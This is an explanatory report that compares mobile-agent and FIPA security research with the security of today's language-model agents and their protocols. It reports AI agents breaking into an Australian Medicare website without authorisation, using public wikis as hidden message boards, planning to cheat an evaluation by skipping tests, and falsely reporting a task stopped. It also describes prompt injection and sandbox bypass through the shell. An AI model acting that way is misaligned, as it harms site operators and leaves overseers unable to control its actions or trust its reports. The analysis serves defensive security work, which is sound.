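# What Mobile-Agent and FIPA Security Research Teaches About Language-Model Agents

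## What were mobile agents and FIPA platforms, and how do language-model agents differ from them?

A software agent is a program that works toward a goal on someone's behalf, without step-by-step direction, and interacts with other programs to do so. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US standards institute NIST, includes in its definition that a software agent can exercise the authority of a person or an organisation. That person or organisation is the agent's principal.

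In the 1990s researchers built mobile agents, which travelled across a network and ran on one machine after another, and communicating agents, which mostly stayed where they were and exchanged messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote the leading standards for communicating agents. Mobile agents required machine owners to run strangers' programs, and program owners to leave their programs and data on strangers' machines. Today's language-model agents also act on a principal's authority when they spend money, read private mail and change files. How much the older security research can help secure them depends on which parts of the old systems have counterparts in the new ones.

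### Mobile agents

A mobile agent is a program that suspends itself on one machine, moves to another with its code and state, and resumes there. The code is the program's instructions, which normally stay the same throughout the journey. The state is whatever changes as the program runs: the values of its variables, the program counter that marks the next instruction, and the stack that tracks unfinished procedures. An agent's host is the machine and agent software it runs on, which many of the old papers call a "platform" or "interpreter". The owner sends the agent out from a home host, which the owner trusts, and the agent's itinerary is the sequence of hosts it visits.

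Farmer, Guttman and Swarup describe a typical case in *Security for Mobile Agents*. A travel agency writes an agent that looks for flights. A customer, who is the agent's principal, sends it to a server at United Airlines, where it queries the database and stores the fares in its state. It then does the same at American Airlines, compares the offers, reserves seats on the server of the airline with the better offer, and returns to the customer with the result. Two competitors therefore run the agent, and either could be a malicious host, meaning one that reads, alters, stops or incorrectly runs the agents it hosts.

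Code moved between machines long before mobile agents. Jansen and Karygiannis trace the idea to the remote job entry terminals of the 1960s, from which users submitted programs to a central computer. An applet, a small Java program that a web browser downloads from a server, arrives without any state and starts at its first instruction. In remote evaluation, a client sends a procedure to a server, which runs it once and returns the result without passing the procedure on. A mobile agent carries its state with it and can continue from one machine to the next.

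Migration is technically closer to remote execution than it sounds. Farmer and colleagues describe an operation, "remote apply", that runs a function on a named remote host. If that function is the rest of the program's own computation, packaged as a value, remote apply migrates the program to that host.

Systems differed in how much of an agent's state travelled with it. Telescript, the agent language of the Silicon Valley company General Magic, moved all of it. *Back to the Future*, a retrospective by company veterans, describes how a single instruction, "Go", packaged the agent's code, data and program counter, and the agent resumed at the destination from the next instruction. D'Agents, a Dartmouth College system originally called Agent Tcl, had a jump command that did much the same. Aglets, which IBM's Tokyo laboratory first released in 1996, carried their variables but not the program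 counter or stack, because standard Java programs could not capture them. An aglet therefore could not resume in the middle of a procedure. The host called a designated method when the aglet arrived, and the programmer had to record the aglet's progress in ordinary variables.

Mobile-agent languages also differed in how they handled data that an agent referred to but did not contain. Farmer and colleagues explain that in Obliq, this data stayed on the machine that created it and the agent kept a network link to it. Kali Scheme instead copied the data every time the agent moved and left the programmer to keep the copies consistent.

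Developers sent agents to remote machines mostly because networks were slow and connections unreliable. Suppose a search of a remote database takes 500 exchanges of 20 kilobytes each, with a tenth of a second for every round trip. Run over the network, the search moves 10 megabytes and spends 50 seconds waiting. A 100-kilobyte agent that makes the same 500 queries on the database's own machine crosses the network twice and moves perhaps a quarter of a megabyte. The advantage depends on these numbers and shrinks as networks get faster. Jansen and Karygiannis discuss latency and network load, along with fault tolerance and the ability to work while the owner is offline.

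Agents that could work while the user's device was offline were central to General Magic's plans. The company's 1995 prospectus described a traveller named Chris, whose agent set out with travel dates, airline preferences and a Visa card number. It went to the airline's "place" on the network, met the airline's resident agent there, and booked the flight. Before returning, it created a second, smaller agent, which slept in the network until shortly before the trip and then woke every hour to check for delays. If the second agent found one, it travelled back to Chris's device to report it, even if the device had been off for days. AT&T launched PersonaLink, a network for such agents, and later shut it down.

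### FIPA platforms

FIPA, a non-profit body registered in Geneva, was founded in 1996. Its core standards covered the environment in which agents run and the language in which they exchange messages. A FIPA platform is an environment that follows those standards. It registers agents, lists their services and carries their messages. Poslad and Calisti's *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms* examines the platform component by component, with stationary agents in mind.

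The Agent Management System was the platform's white pages, a directory where every agent had to register its name. Registering committed an agent to reporting significant changes, such as its own shutdown, and to letting the Agent Management System control its life cycle. An agent could still refuse an order to terminate. The platform then had to kill the program directly, if the implementation allowed it, or remove the agent from the directory, which made it invisible.

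The Directory Facilitator is a yellow-pages directory where agents file descriptions of the services they offer and search for services they need. Anyone may read a description, but only the agent that filed it may change it.

The Agent Communication Channel carries messages within and between platforms. In FIPA's 1997 specifications, the channel was itself an agent, so an agent that wanted to send a message to another platform first had to send the channel a message asking it to forward the original. Critics found this inefficient, and FIPA turned the channel into an ordinary service that programs call directly.

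The channel carries messages in FIPA's agent communication language, or ACL. Each message starts with a performative, which gives the type of act, such as a request, a refusal or a piece of information. It then gives the sender, the receiver, the content, and the ontology, which is the vocabulary that gives the content its meaning. An agent that needs a flight price would look up a seller in the Directory Facilitator and send it a "request". If all goes well, the seller replies with an "agree" and then an "inform" with the price, in that order because FIPA also standardised whole conversations. An agent that cannot interpret a message answers "not-understood", and being able to send this reply was one of the minimum requirements for compliance.

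FIPA also gave each performative a formal meaning in a logic of belief and intention. Roughly, to send an "inform", an agent must believe the content and intend the receiver to believe it too. Poslad and Calisti point out that these definitions hold only if agents are truthful. A receiver cannot inspect the sender's beliefs and intentions to check.

For transport, the platform put the message in an envelope and called the pair a letter. The envelope held the destination and the return address, and under a 1998 proposal that FIPA later dropped it could also hold instructions such as "confidentiality high" and "integrity high". To honour instructions like these a platform needs cryptography, and three basic tools recur throughout the research on both kinds of agent:

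- A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.
- A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute from a piece of data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check, so it shows who signed and whether the data has changed since.
- With public-key encryption anyone can encrypt data under the recipient's public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

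Signatures protect a mobile agent's code more easily than its state. The code's author can sign it once, and every host on the itinerary can verify the signature, as Farmer and colleagues note. The sender can also sign whatever else stays fixed. But the state has to change along the way, so no signature made before the agent leaves can cover the later state.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only takes in text and produces text. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, assembles the model's input, holds its credentials and carries out its tool calls.

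At the start of each turn, the runtime sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's task, a description of every available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model usually writes some reasoning. If it needs a tool, it also writes a short structured passage, typically in JSON, with the tool's name and arguments. The runtime reads that passage, applies any restrictions its operator has set, makes the call and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats with the longer record until the model answers without requesting a tool. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as thinking, acting and observing, and adds that an agent can often use a new tool as soon as a description of it appears in the input.

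Short-term memory is the record itself, which lasts for a session and must fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once. Longer-term memory is stored outside the model, in files and databases that the agent searches as needed. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while the agent works.

Two open protocols connect such agents to outside systems. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools the model can invoke, resources it can read, and ready-made prompts. The application around the model opens a separate client for each server. MCP's documents call this application the "host", but this report treats it as part of the runtime and uses "host" only in its older sense. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*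 (2026) describes a design in which the application keeps the full conversation history, and each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers.

The current version is dated 2026-07-28, and in a mid-November roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) set a target of 30 March 2027 for the next one. The July version removed sessions. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced the change.

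Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file, usually at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, that states what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed, rejected or waiting for input. Messages carry text, files or structured data between the agents, and an Artifact is what the task produced. The remote agent is opaque to the delegating agent, which sees its card and the progress of the task but never its model, memory, tools or plan.

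It is hard to tell how widely A2A is used in practice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. However, the foundation now houses the protocol, so it is not a neutral source. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) counted only five users among 22 AI firms. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list the stable version, 1.0.0, as the protocol version for the company's November release.

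### Where the parts correspond

| Job | Mobile-agent system | FIPA platform | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | The agent's code | The agent's code | The model, from the text in its input |
| Carrying it out | The current host | The agent's own machine | The runtime, or a remote tool |
| Keeping the state | The agent, which takes it along | The agent, in place | The runtime, mostly as text |
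| Vouching for identity | Signatures on the agent's fixed parts | Agent Management System | Web domain, login credentials, sometimes a signed Agent Card |
| Listing services | Varied by system | Directory Facilitator | MCP tool lists and registry, A2A Agent Cards |
| Moving things | Transfer of the whole agent | Communication channel, carrying ACL | Web requests under MCP or A2A |

FIPA's column fits the new agents fairly well. An A2A task that goes from submitted to working to completed follows much the same course as FIPA's request, agree and inform, and A2A's "rejected" corresponds to ACL's "refuse". The large difference is in how messages get their meaning. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ACL's formal definitions and shared ontologies with MCP and A2A, where a model interprets descriptions in ordinary language.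 That makes a new service far easier to add, since nobody has to agree on a vocabulary first. It also means that a tool's description steers the model, regardless of who wrote it.

The mobile agent's host has no single counterpart in a language-model agent. A mobile agent had one host at a time, which held its code, executed it and could read its state. A language-model agent depends at once on a model provider, the operator of its runtime, and the tools and pages it uses.

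The model provider most resembles the part of a mobile-agent host that executed the program. It receives the whole input on every turn and returns every decision, so it could in principle read everything or run the agent incorrectly, and the principal would have a hard time telling. The runtime's operator keeps the record and the credentials and turns the model's text into actions. A runtime on the user's own laptop resembles the home host. If a company runs it as a cloud service, the runtime is on somebody else's machine, and the concerns about hosts from mobile-agent research apply. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware is both model provider and runtime operator.

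Tools and web pages have access to much less. A tool on a remote server receives little more than the arguments of the call, whereas the second airline in the flight search could open the agent's state and read the first airline's fares. But the tool's reply goes into the record and from there into the model's input, next to the principal's own instructions. Text planted there so that the model will follow it as an instruction is a prompt injection. The separation between MCP servers does not stop the model from copying a passage from one server's reply into its next call to another. So although the agent usually stays in one place, some text passes from server to server, much as a mobile agent did on its itinerary.

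Language-model agents also delegate work differently. The owner of a mobile agent sent the agent's program to a host, which could inspect all of its code and data. With A2A, an agent sends a description of the job, and the receiving agent does the work with its own program, which the sender cannot see. The receiver therefore does not have to run a stranger's code, but the sender can judge the work only by its result.

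Language-model agents can still involve foreign code. An MCP server can be a local process, which means the user has installed someone else's program on the machine that runs the agent. Many agents also write programs and send them to a remote machine to run, which is effectively remote evaluation. Migration is possible too. An agent's weights do not change while it works, so the record and its files hold most of its state, and an operator can copy them to another machine and resume there. This would be closer to an aglet than to a Telescript agent, because the data arrives and the program restarts from an agreed point.

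Finally, a signature covers less of what determines an agent's behavior than it used to. When an author signed a mobile agent's code, a host knew which rules would act on the agent's state, even if the state had already passed through several other hosts. A signature on a language-model agent's runtime identifies the program that passes text to and from the model. The agent's next action depends on the model's weights, which the provider usually holds, and on a record that includes text from every tool it has used and page it has read.

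## Which attacks did the early researchers expect, and do today's incidents fit their list?

The 1999 NIST report by Jansen and Karygiannis, Special Publication 800-19, sorts attacks by attacker and target. Its model of an agent system has two parts, the agent and the host. An agent can attack its host or another agent on the same host, a host can attack an agent it is running, and an outsider can attack the system over the network. The outsider may itself be an agent or a host, since this last category includes attacks on agents running on other hosts.

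Most of these attacks already existed in ordinary networked software, but Jansen and Karygiannis thought mobile agents created many more opportunities for such attacks. NIST withdrew their report in August 2018, noting that technology had become significantly more complex.

### Attacks by agents

Agents arrived on a host without any review by its operator. An agent could use up the machine's resources until other work stopped, which is a denial-of-service attack. It could read data it had no right to, including data left in a cache. It could also masquerade as another agent to gain access or shift blame for its actions.

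Agents on the same host could harm each other too. One might pose as a well-known shop to collect credit card numbers, or deny a deal it had made. If the host isolated its agents poorly, one agent could call another agent's procedures directly, reset that agent to its initial state, or rewrite its code, turning a trusted agent into a malicious one.

An agent can deny service to another agent just by sending it messages. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that even an agent that blocks unwanted messages has to spend some processing on each one, and that if the host charges for processor time, the victim pays for it. An attacker could also draw an agent into an endless conversation, or an elaborate one meant only to tie it up. It could also give the agent false or useless information, so that the agent finishes late or gets the wrong answer.

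Endless conversations are a bigger problem for language-model agents, because the runtime normally sends the model the whole record on every turn. Suppose each exchange between two agents adds 500 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill text. After *n* exchanges, each agent's model has read 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. After 200 exchanges, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but each model has read about 10 million. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, but the bill still grows with the square of the conversation's length.

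The runtime can stop this with a limit on turns or spending. Ordinary code does the counting, so nothing the other agent writes can override the limit, but somebody has to set it. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, include missing rate limits and quotas among twelve weaknesses they look for in the new agent protocols.

### Attacks by hosts and outsiders

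A malicious host could delay an agent's stock market order, refuse to run the agent, or terminate it without telling anyone. Other agents might then wait forever for its result. The host could also keep an agent busy by creating new work faster than the agent could finish it. Jansen and Karygiannis call this livelock, and note that a programming error can cause it too.

A host could observe every instruction an agent executed and all of its unencrypted data. Even if the host could not read the agent's messages, its operator could learn from where they were sent. If an agent contacted a travel agency, for example, its owner would probably be away from home soon, and the operator could tell a suitcase manufacturer or burglars.

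The host could also change what the agent did. It might turn a "sell" message into a "buy", or run the agent on a modified interpreter that produced wrong results. By the time anyone noticed, the agent might have visited several more hosts and changed so much that nobody could tell which host had tampered with it.

Outsiders could use all the conventional methods of breaking into a computer, including attack scripts that anyone could download. They could also capture an agent's purchase order and send it again, so that the agent bought more than its owner wanted. An eavesdropper could learn a lot from the pattern of messages alone. If a buyer's agent sends a seller three messages, reports home once and then sends the seller two more, while the seller contacts a credit agency and then its bank, the buyer and seller have probably agreed on a sale.

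Even a security measure could help an attacker. Many systems shut down services once the audit log, the record of security-relevant events, was full, so an attacker could force a shutdown by filling the log with failed logins.

### How a current threat list compares

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, according to OWASP (2025). Three leaders of the project, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten entries and give a real incident for most of them. Where each entry belongs among the NIST categories is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable sorting looks like this:

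| OWASP entry | Nearest NIST category | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Host against agent, or outsiders | Partial | Planted text redirects the agent as altered code would, but the attacker needs no access to the code. |
| 2. Tool misuse | Agent against host | Partial | The agent does harm with tools it has permission to use. NIST's threat was access without permission. |
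| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Agent against host | Close | Leaked credentials let an agent exceed its authority, as in masquerade and unauthorised access. |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Agent against host, or host against agent | Partial | A poisoned component can attack the machine or mislead the agent. NIST's model has no suppliers. |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Agent against host | Close | Harmful code runs on the machine, although the agent may have only just written it. |
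| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Host against agent | Partial | False data alters the agent's state and its later decisions, but the attacker need not control the host. |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Agent against agent, or outsiders | Close | Both lists include forged and intercepted messages. The category depends on whether the agents share a host. |
| 8. Cascading failures | Agent against agent | Partial | NIST's report covers agents stuck waiting for one another, but not a fault that grows as it spreads. |
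| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | None | None | The agent's output deceives a person into approving something harmful. NIST's model covers attacks on agents and hosts only. |
| 10. Rogue agents | Agent against host | Partial | NIST's rogue agent carries malicious code. A language-model agent can go wrong without any. |

Only three of the ten fit the early list closely, and all three involve familiar problems with credentials, code or messages. Goal hijack and memory poisoning fit less well because an attacker can use prompt injection, which requires only text that the agent will read. In 1999, changing an agent's behavior required control of the host, or at least access to the agent's code or data.

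Some of the old threats have no heading of their own among OWASP's ten. One is denial of service between agents, including endless conversations. Another is a host that spies on the agents it runs or executes them incorrectly, although a model provider or cloud operator could do both. One possible reason this second threat has no heading is that companies usually choose these providers and have contracts with them, whereas a mobile agent might visit hosts its owner knew little about.

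### Threats that arise over time

Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, studied MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents agree on how to communicate by sharing documents that describe a protocol. ANP lets agents find and authenticate one another without a central authority.

The researchers group weaknesses by when they appear rather than by who attacks whom, with four in a system's creation, four in its operation and four in its updates. They score each weakness from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 1 to 3 for impact, then multiply the two scores and count a result of 6 or 9 as high risk. They based the scores on the protocols' specifications and design because there were too few public deployments to provide incident data. The scores therefore indicate which weaknesses a design allows, but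 are little evidence of how often anyone exploits them.

The 1999 categories leave out much of what can go wrong in an update. An agent may keep a permission that its operator meant to revoke, or someone may reinstall an old version with a known flaw. In a "rug pull", a tool works properly until agents depend on it, and then its operator changes what it does. A signature would have exposed such a change in a mobile agent's code, but the operator of a remote tool can replace the program at any time without users seeing the change.

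A malicious tool with an attractive name or description can also get work meant for another tool. An attacker can give a command the same name as an existing one, so a user who wants to delete temporary files may delete the logs instead.

Many of these problems fit the NIST scheme. A tool under a false name is masquerading, and a permission that remains after an update leads to unauthorised access. The newer model adds the point at which someone could have prevented the problem, such as when the operator registered the tool or installed the update.

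### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency Services Australia runs the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files,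 and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

The agent ran on computers outside Services Australia and reached its site over the internet, so the incident falls under unauthorised access in NIST's fourth category. But the agent also got the server to execute its instructions, as a host would. For a short time the server was in effect one of the agent's hosts, without its operator's consent, so the breach also fits the category of agent against host.

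The same ambiguity appears in more routine cases. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents out of the company. Suppose the trick is text in a supplier's invoice. The supplier has changed the agent's behavior, as a malicious host might have, and the agent then uses the company's email tool against the company, as an agent attacking its host would.

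The NIST categories also indicated who should act. Jansen and Karygiannis divide their countermeasures into those that protect hosts and those that protect agents. In the invoice case, restricting the email tool would protect the company even if the agent followed the planted text, while filtering incoming documents might keep the agent from seeing that text. An investigator who put the incident in only one category could easily miss one of these defences.

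### Harm without an attacker

The breach of the Medicare site is harder to classify by cause. Nobody is known to have told the agent to break in, and there is no sign that an attacker had taken control of it. OpenAI wrote in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It also called for better ways to handle AI cyber behavior, "whether malicious or unintentional".

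Jansen and Karygiannis allowed for accidents. They wrote that an agent could overload a host because of an attack script or a programming error, and might deny that a transaction took place because of a misunderstanding. For programming errors, they listed standard precautions, including testing, design reviews and configuration management. These work best when somebody can find and correct the faulty instruction.

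A language-model agent can do damage even if its runtime works as designed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent that could control a user's computer remotely through SSH. The agent made unintended changes to the system that left the computer unusable. The model had composed the commands itself, so nobody could have found them by reviewing the runtime's code beforehand.

One could still call such cases programming errors in a broad sense. OpenAI trained the model, ran it without the usual safeguards and let it reach the internet, and the Medicare server had a conventional vulnerability. People could have decided differently at each point. This is a good argument about responsibility, but the behavior is still hard to find in advance, because testers can try a model on many tasks and miss the one on which it breaks into a server.

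Even the current vocabulary tends to assume an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines them as "compromised or malicious" agents, which poorly describes an agent that damages a computer while trying to do its job. Anbiaee and colleagues include accidental sources of harm, but their examples are configuration errors, mismatched versions and changes in the software a system depends on. The category of cascading failures fits accidents more easily because a single fault can start one, as Auth0, which sells login software, explains in its summary of the OWASP list.

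Unintended behavior can also involve people who never agreed to deal with an agent. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used public wikis as improvised message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the news agency had earlier found a swarm of them on a German wiki. Unlike agents on a FIPA platform, these agents used somebody else's message channel.

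Such incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, but sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and had also taken months to discover or disclose those two.

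Jansen and Karygiannis wanted hosts to log every security-relevant event along with the agent responsible, and warned that a mobile agent would leave separate, partial records on different hosts. The same problem arises when an agent's runtime and the server it contacts belong to different organisations. However, the runtime's record can include the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, which a mobile agent's log did not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

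The Australian government has begun to change the law in response. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the breach "completely unacceptable", although its direct implications were minor. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct.

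## How can a host protect itself from an agent it did not write?

A mobile-agent host ran programs written by strangers. Computer security already had a model for controlling such programs, the reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether a program may use a resource such as a file. Jansen and Karygiannis list three requirements for a reference monitor: it must check every access, so that no program can bypass it; programs must not be able to tamper with it; and it must be small enough to analyse and test.

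Engineers had built reference monitors since the early 1980s. But a mobile-agent host often ran many agents inside a single program, where the operating system could not tell them apart, so researchers looked for finer controls.

### Confining the code

Software fault isolation rewrites an untrusted module's machine code before the module runs. The host assigns the module its own range of memory, and a tool adds instructions that force every address the module uses into that range. Suppose the range covers all addresses that begin with the hexadecimal digits 20. The added instructions overwrite the first two digits of any address the module computes, so a write to 35001234 changes 20001234 instead, and the module can damage only its own data. The tool confines jumps in the same way, so the module cannot run code outside its range.

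This works even for languages such as C, in which a program can try to write to any address. It also adds little overhead when modules call each other often, because they can share one process, and trusted modules run at full speed. However, a module that stays within its memory can still loop forever or return a wrong answer, and the host must separately check requests for files and network connections.

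Many agent systems instead used an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's commands one by one. The interpreter's developer can leave out a dangerous command or replace it with a safer one. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest leaving out any command that runs an arbitrary string of data as a program.

Safe-Tcl, an extension of the scripting language Tcl, began as a way to run programs that arrived by email. Borenstein and Rose's original version had one unrestricted interpreter and one without commands for opening files or starting processes. *Safe Tcl* (Levy and Ousterhout, 1995) extended the design to any number of restricted interpreters, so that agents that distrusted each other could meet on the same host. *The Safe-Tcl Security Model* (Levy, Demailly and colleagues) calls this a "padded cell" approach, because a program in a restricted interpreter cannot interact directly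 with anything outside it.

The host uses aliases to give agents controlled access to resources outside the cell. A host that wants agents to read its price lists but no other files can add an alias called "readprice" to the cell. When an agent calls this command, the unrestricted interpreter runs the host's own procedure, which checks the file name, reads the file and returns the contents. Levy and Ousterhout compare aliases to system calls, through which an ordinary program requests services from the operating system.

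An alias is only as safe as the procedure it calls. If "readprice" accepts any name that starts with "prices/", an agent may be able to ask for "prices/../passwords" and get a file from another directory. In 1995, Safe-Tcl also could not limit how much memory or processor time an agent used.

In Java, the most common language for mobile agents, a verifier checked downloaded code before it ran. It confirmed that the code respected Java's data types and could not, for example, treat a number as a reference to an object. Java also kept downloaded code in a separate name space. While the code ran, the security manager allowed or denied each request for a file, a connection or another system resource. But Java could not track how much memory, processor time or network capacity each agent used.

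### Signatures and proofs

A host could also decide which agents to admit. A digital signature on an agent's code identifies the signer but does not show how the code will behave. Jansen and Karygiannis explain that authors' signatures originally served as digital shrink wrap, and the software still came with the usual disclaimers of warranty. Many users of Authenticode, Microsoft's signing system, took a signature as a reason to trust the software. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that this could be disastrous.

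An independent reviewer could sign the code instead. That signature would mean more, but earlier government evaluations of trusted computers had shown that good reviews were hard to get quickly. Agent systems also used the owner's signature to establish an agent's authority. Researchers proposed state appraisal and path histories to check what might have happened to an agent on earlier hosts.

Proof-carrying code removes the need to trust the program's author. The host publishes a safety policy, the author sends a proof that the program obeys it, and the host checks the proof before running the program. This check is simple and mechanical, although the proof itself can be hard to find.

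Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of an operating system with a table that has one entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. Users may install their own code to work on their entry, but the code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The system passes the entry's address to the code in a register, r0. Slightly simplified, it guarantees the following in advance:

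readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

Take a program of four instructions. It loads the tag, jumps to the end if the tag is zero, otherwise writes to the data word, and returns. To find out what must hold for this program to be safe, the host works backwards from the last instruction. The return requires nothing. The write requires writable(r0 + 8), but the jump means that this matters only if the tag is not zero. The load requires readable(r0). Together these give the program's safety predicate:

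readable(r0) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

Both parts follow directly from the guarantee, so the proof is very short. Without the jump, the predicate would have been readable(r0) ∧ writable(r0 + 8). Nobody could prove that, because the guarantee does not cover writing to the data word when the tag is zero.

The host derives the predicate from the code it received, so an author cannot use a proof about some other program. If someone alters the code on the way, the proof will normally fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

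Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic for an application. The host checked each proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter without further checks. These filters were faster than filters protected by software fault isolation or written in a safe language.

Their filters had no loops, however, and they could generate all the proofs automatically. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and no tool can find one for every program. Necula and Lee considered proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Jansen and Karygiannis added that proofs could become very large and that the method depended on the host's hardware and operating environment. A proof also covers only the policy, so a flight-search agent proven to respect every memory boundary could still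 book the wrong flight.

### How real hosts performed

SeMoA, a Java server from the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics in Darmstadt, combined several of these defences. Roth and Jalali-Sohi's *Concepts and Architecture of a Security-centric Mobile Agent Server* compares it to an onion because an agent had to pass through several layers before any of its code ran.

SeMoA servers first authenticated each other and encrypted the connection. The arriving agent then went through filters that verified its signatures, decrypted the parts meant for this server and assigned permissions. Permissions could depend on the agent's owner, on whoever had last changed its state and on the server that had sent it. SeMoA loaded a class, a unit of Java code, only if its hash matched one that the owner had signed. Another filter inspected the code and rejected classes with a method that could interfere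 with Java's memory management. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, and agents could reach each other's objects only through stand-ins that the server could disconnect.

Roth and Jalali-Sohi acknowledged that an agent could still use up all the memory, because Java had no proper way to prevent it. An agent could also refuse to stop, because Java's "stop" command worked by raising an error inside the agent, and the agent could catch the error and carry on. SeMoA asked agents to finish and relied on their cooperation. If one misbehaved, the signature at least gave the operator a chance of tracing its owner.

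In *Evaluating the Security Of Three Java-Based Mobile Agent Systems* (2001), Fischmeister, Vigna and Kemmerer attacked Aglets, Jumping Beans and Grasshopper on a test network. All three systems had access-control lists and a Java security manager, and agents defeated the controls in each.

In Aglets, an agent could deliberately cause an error and read the names of the host's internal classes from the error report. It could then use Java's reflection feature, which lets a program inspect classes, to see what else those classes contained. Through one of them, the agent could reach the database of security policies and rewrite the host's policies, because the security manager did not check changes to the database. An agent could also display a fake login window, without the warning banner that Aglets was supposed to add, and mail the user's password to an attacker.

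A Jumping Beans agent could shut down the whole system with a single standard Java call. Jumping Beans also had a sensible rule that agents could lose permissions but never gain them. The rule had no exceptions, so if an agent gave up all access to itself, even the central controller could not remove it. Somebody had to delete the stored state by hand and restart the system.

In Grasshopper, an agent could send the quit keystrokes to the host's window, wait for the confirmation dialog and press return. The developers had not written the check that should have prevented this.

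Most of these attacks used a path the security manager did not cover, and two changed the policy itself. Newer versions of all three systems were already out when the evaluation appeared, so some of the flaws may have been fixed. But the mistakes were easy to make, because Java had many sensitive operations, and a developer who missed one could leave the whole host open.

### Sandboxes for language-model agents

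A mobile-agent host accepted agents from strangers, whereas a developer normally installs a coding agent on purpose. But the developer did not write the agent either, and cannot know in advance which commands the model will choose.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three requirements for a reference monitor to current defences. A rule in the prompt, such as "please stay in this directory", meets none of them. The model may not follow it, planted text can override it, and nobody can verify beforehand how the model will respond. Runtime checks and sandboxes do much better. In a sandbox, the operating system limits the agent's access to files and the network regardless of what the model writes.

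Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT, the five agent systems that Li and colleagues examined, all offer a sandbox. This finding does not cover how many people run them with the sandbox on, or how much access they allow inside it.

Li and colleagues also experimented on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that access checks were built into individual tools. If the file tool blocked a write to some location, the agent could make the same change through the shell, which runs operating-system commands. This is much the same mistake as in the Java systems of 2001.

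Other findings also resemble the old ones. An agent could report that it had stopped a task while the underlying process kept running. The agents had no built-in limits on memory, processes or tokens, and sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. The experiments tested particular product versions with no user present to approve actions, so the details will change.

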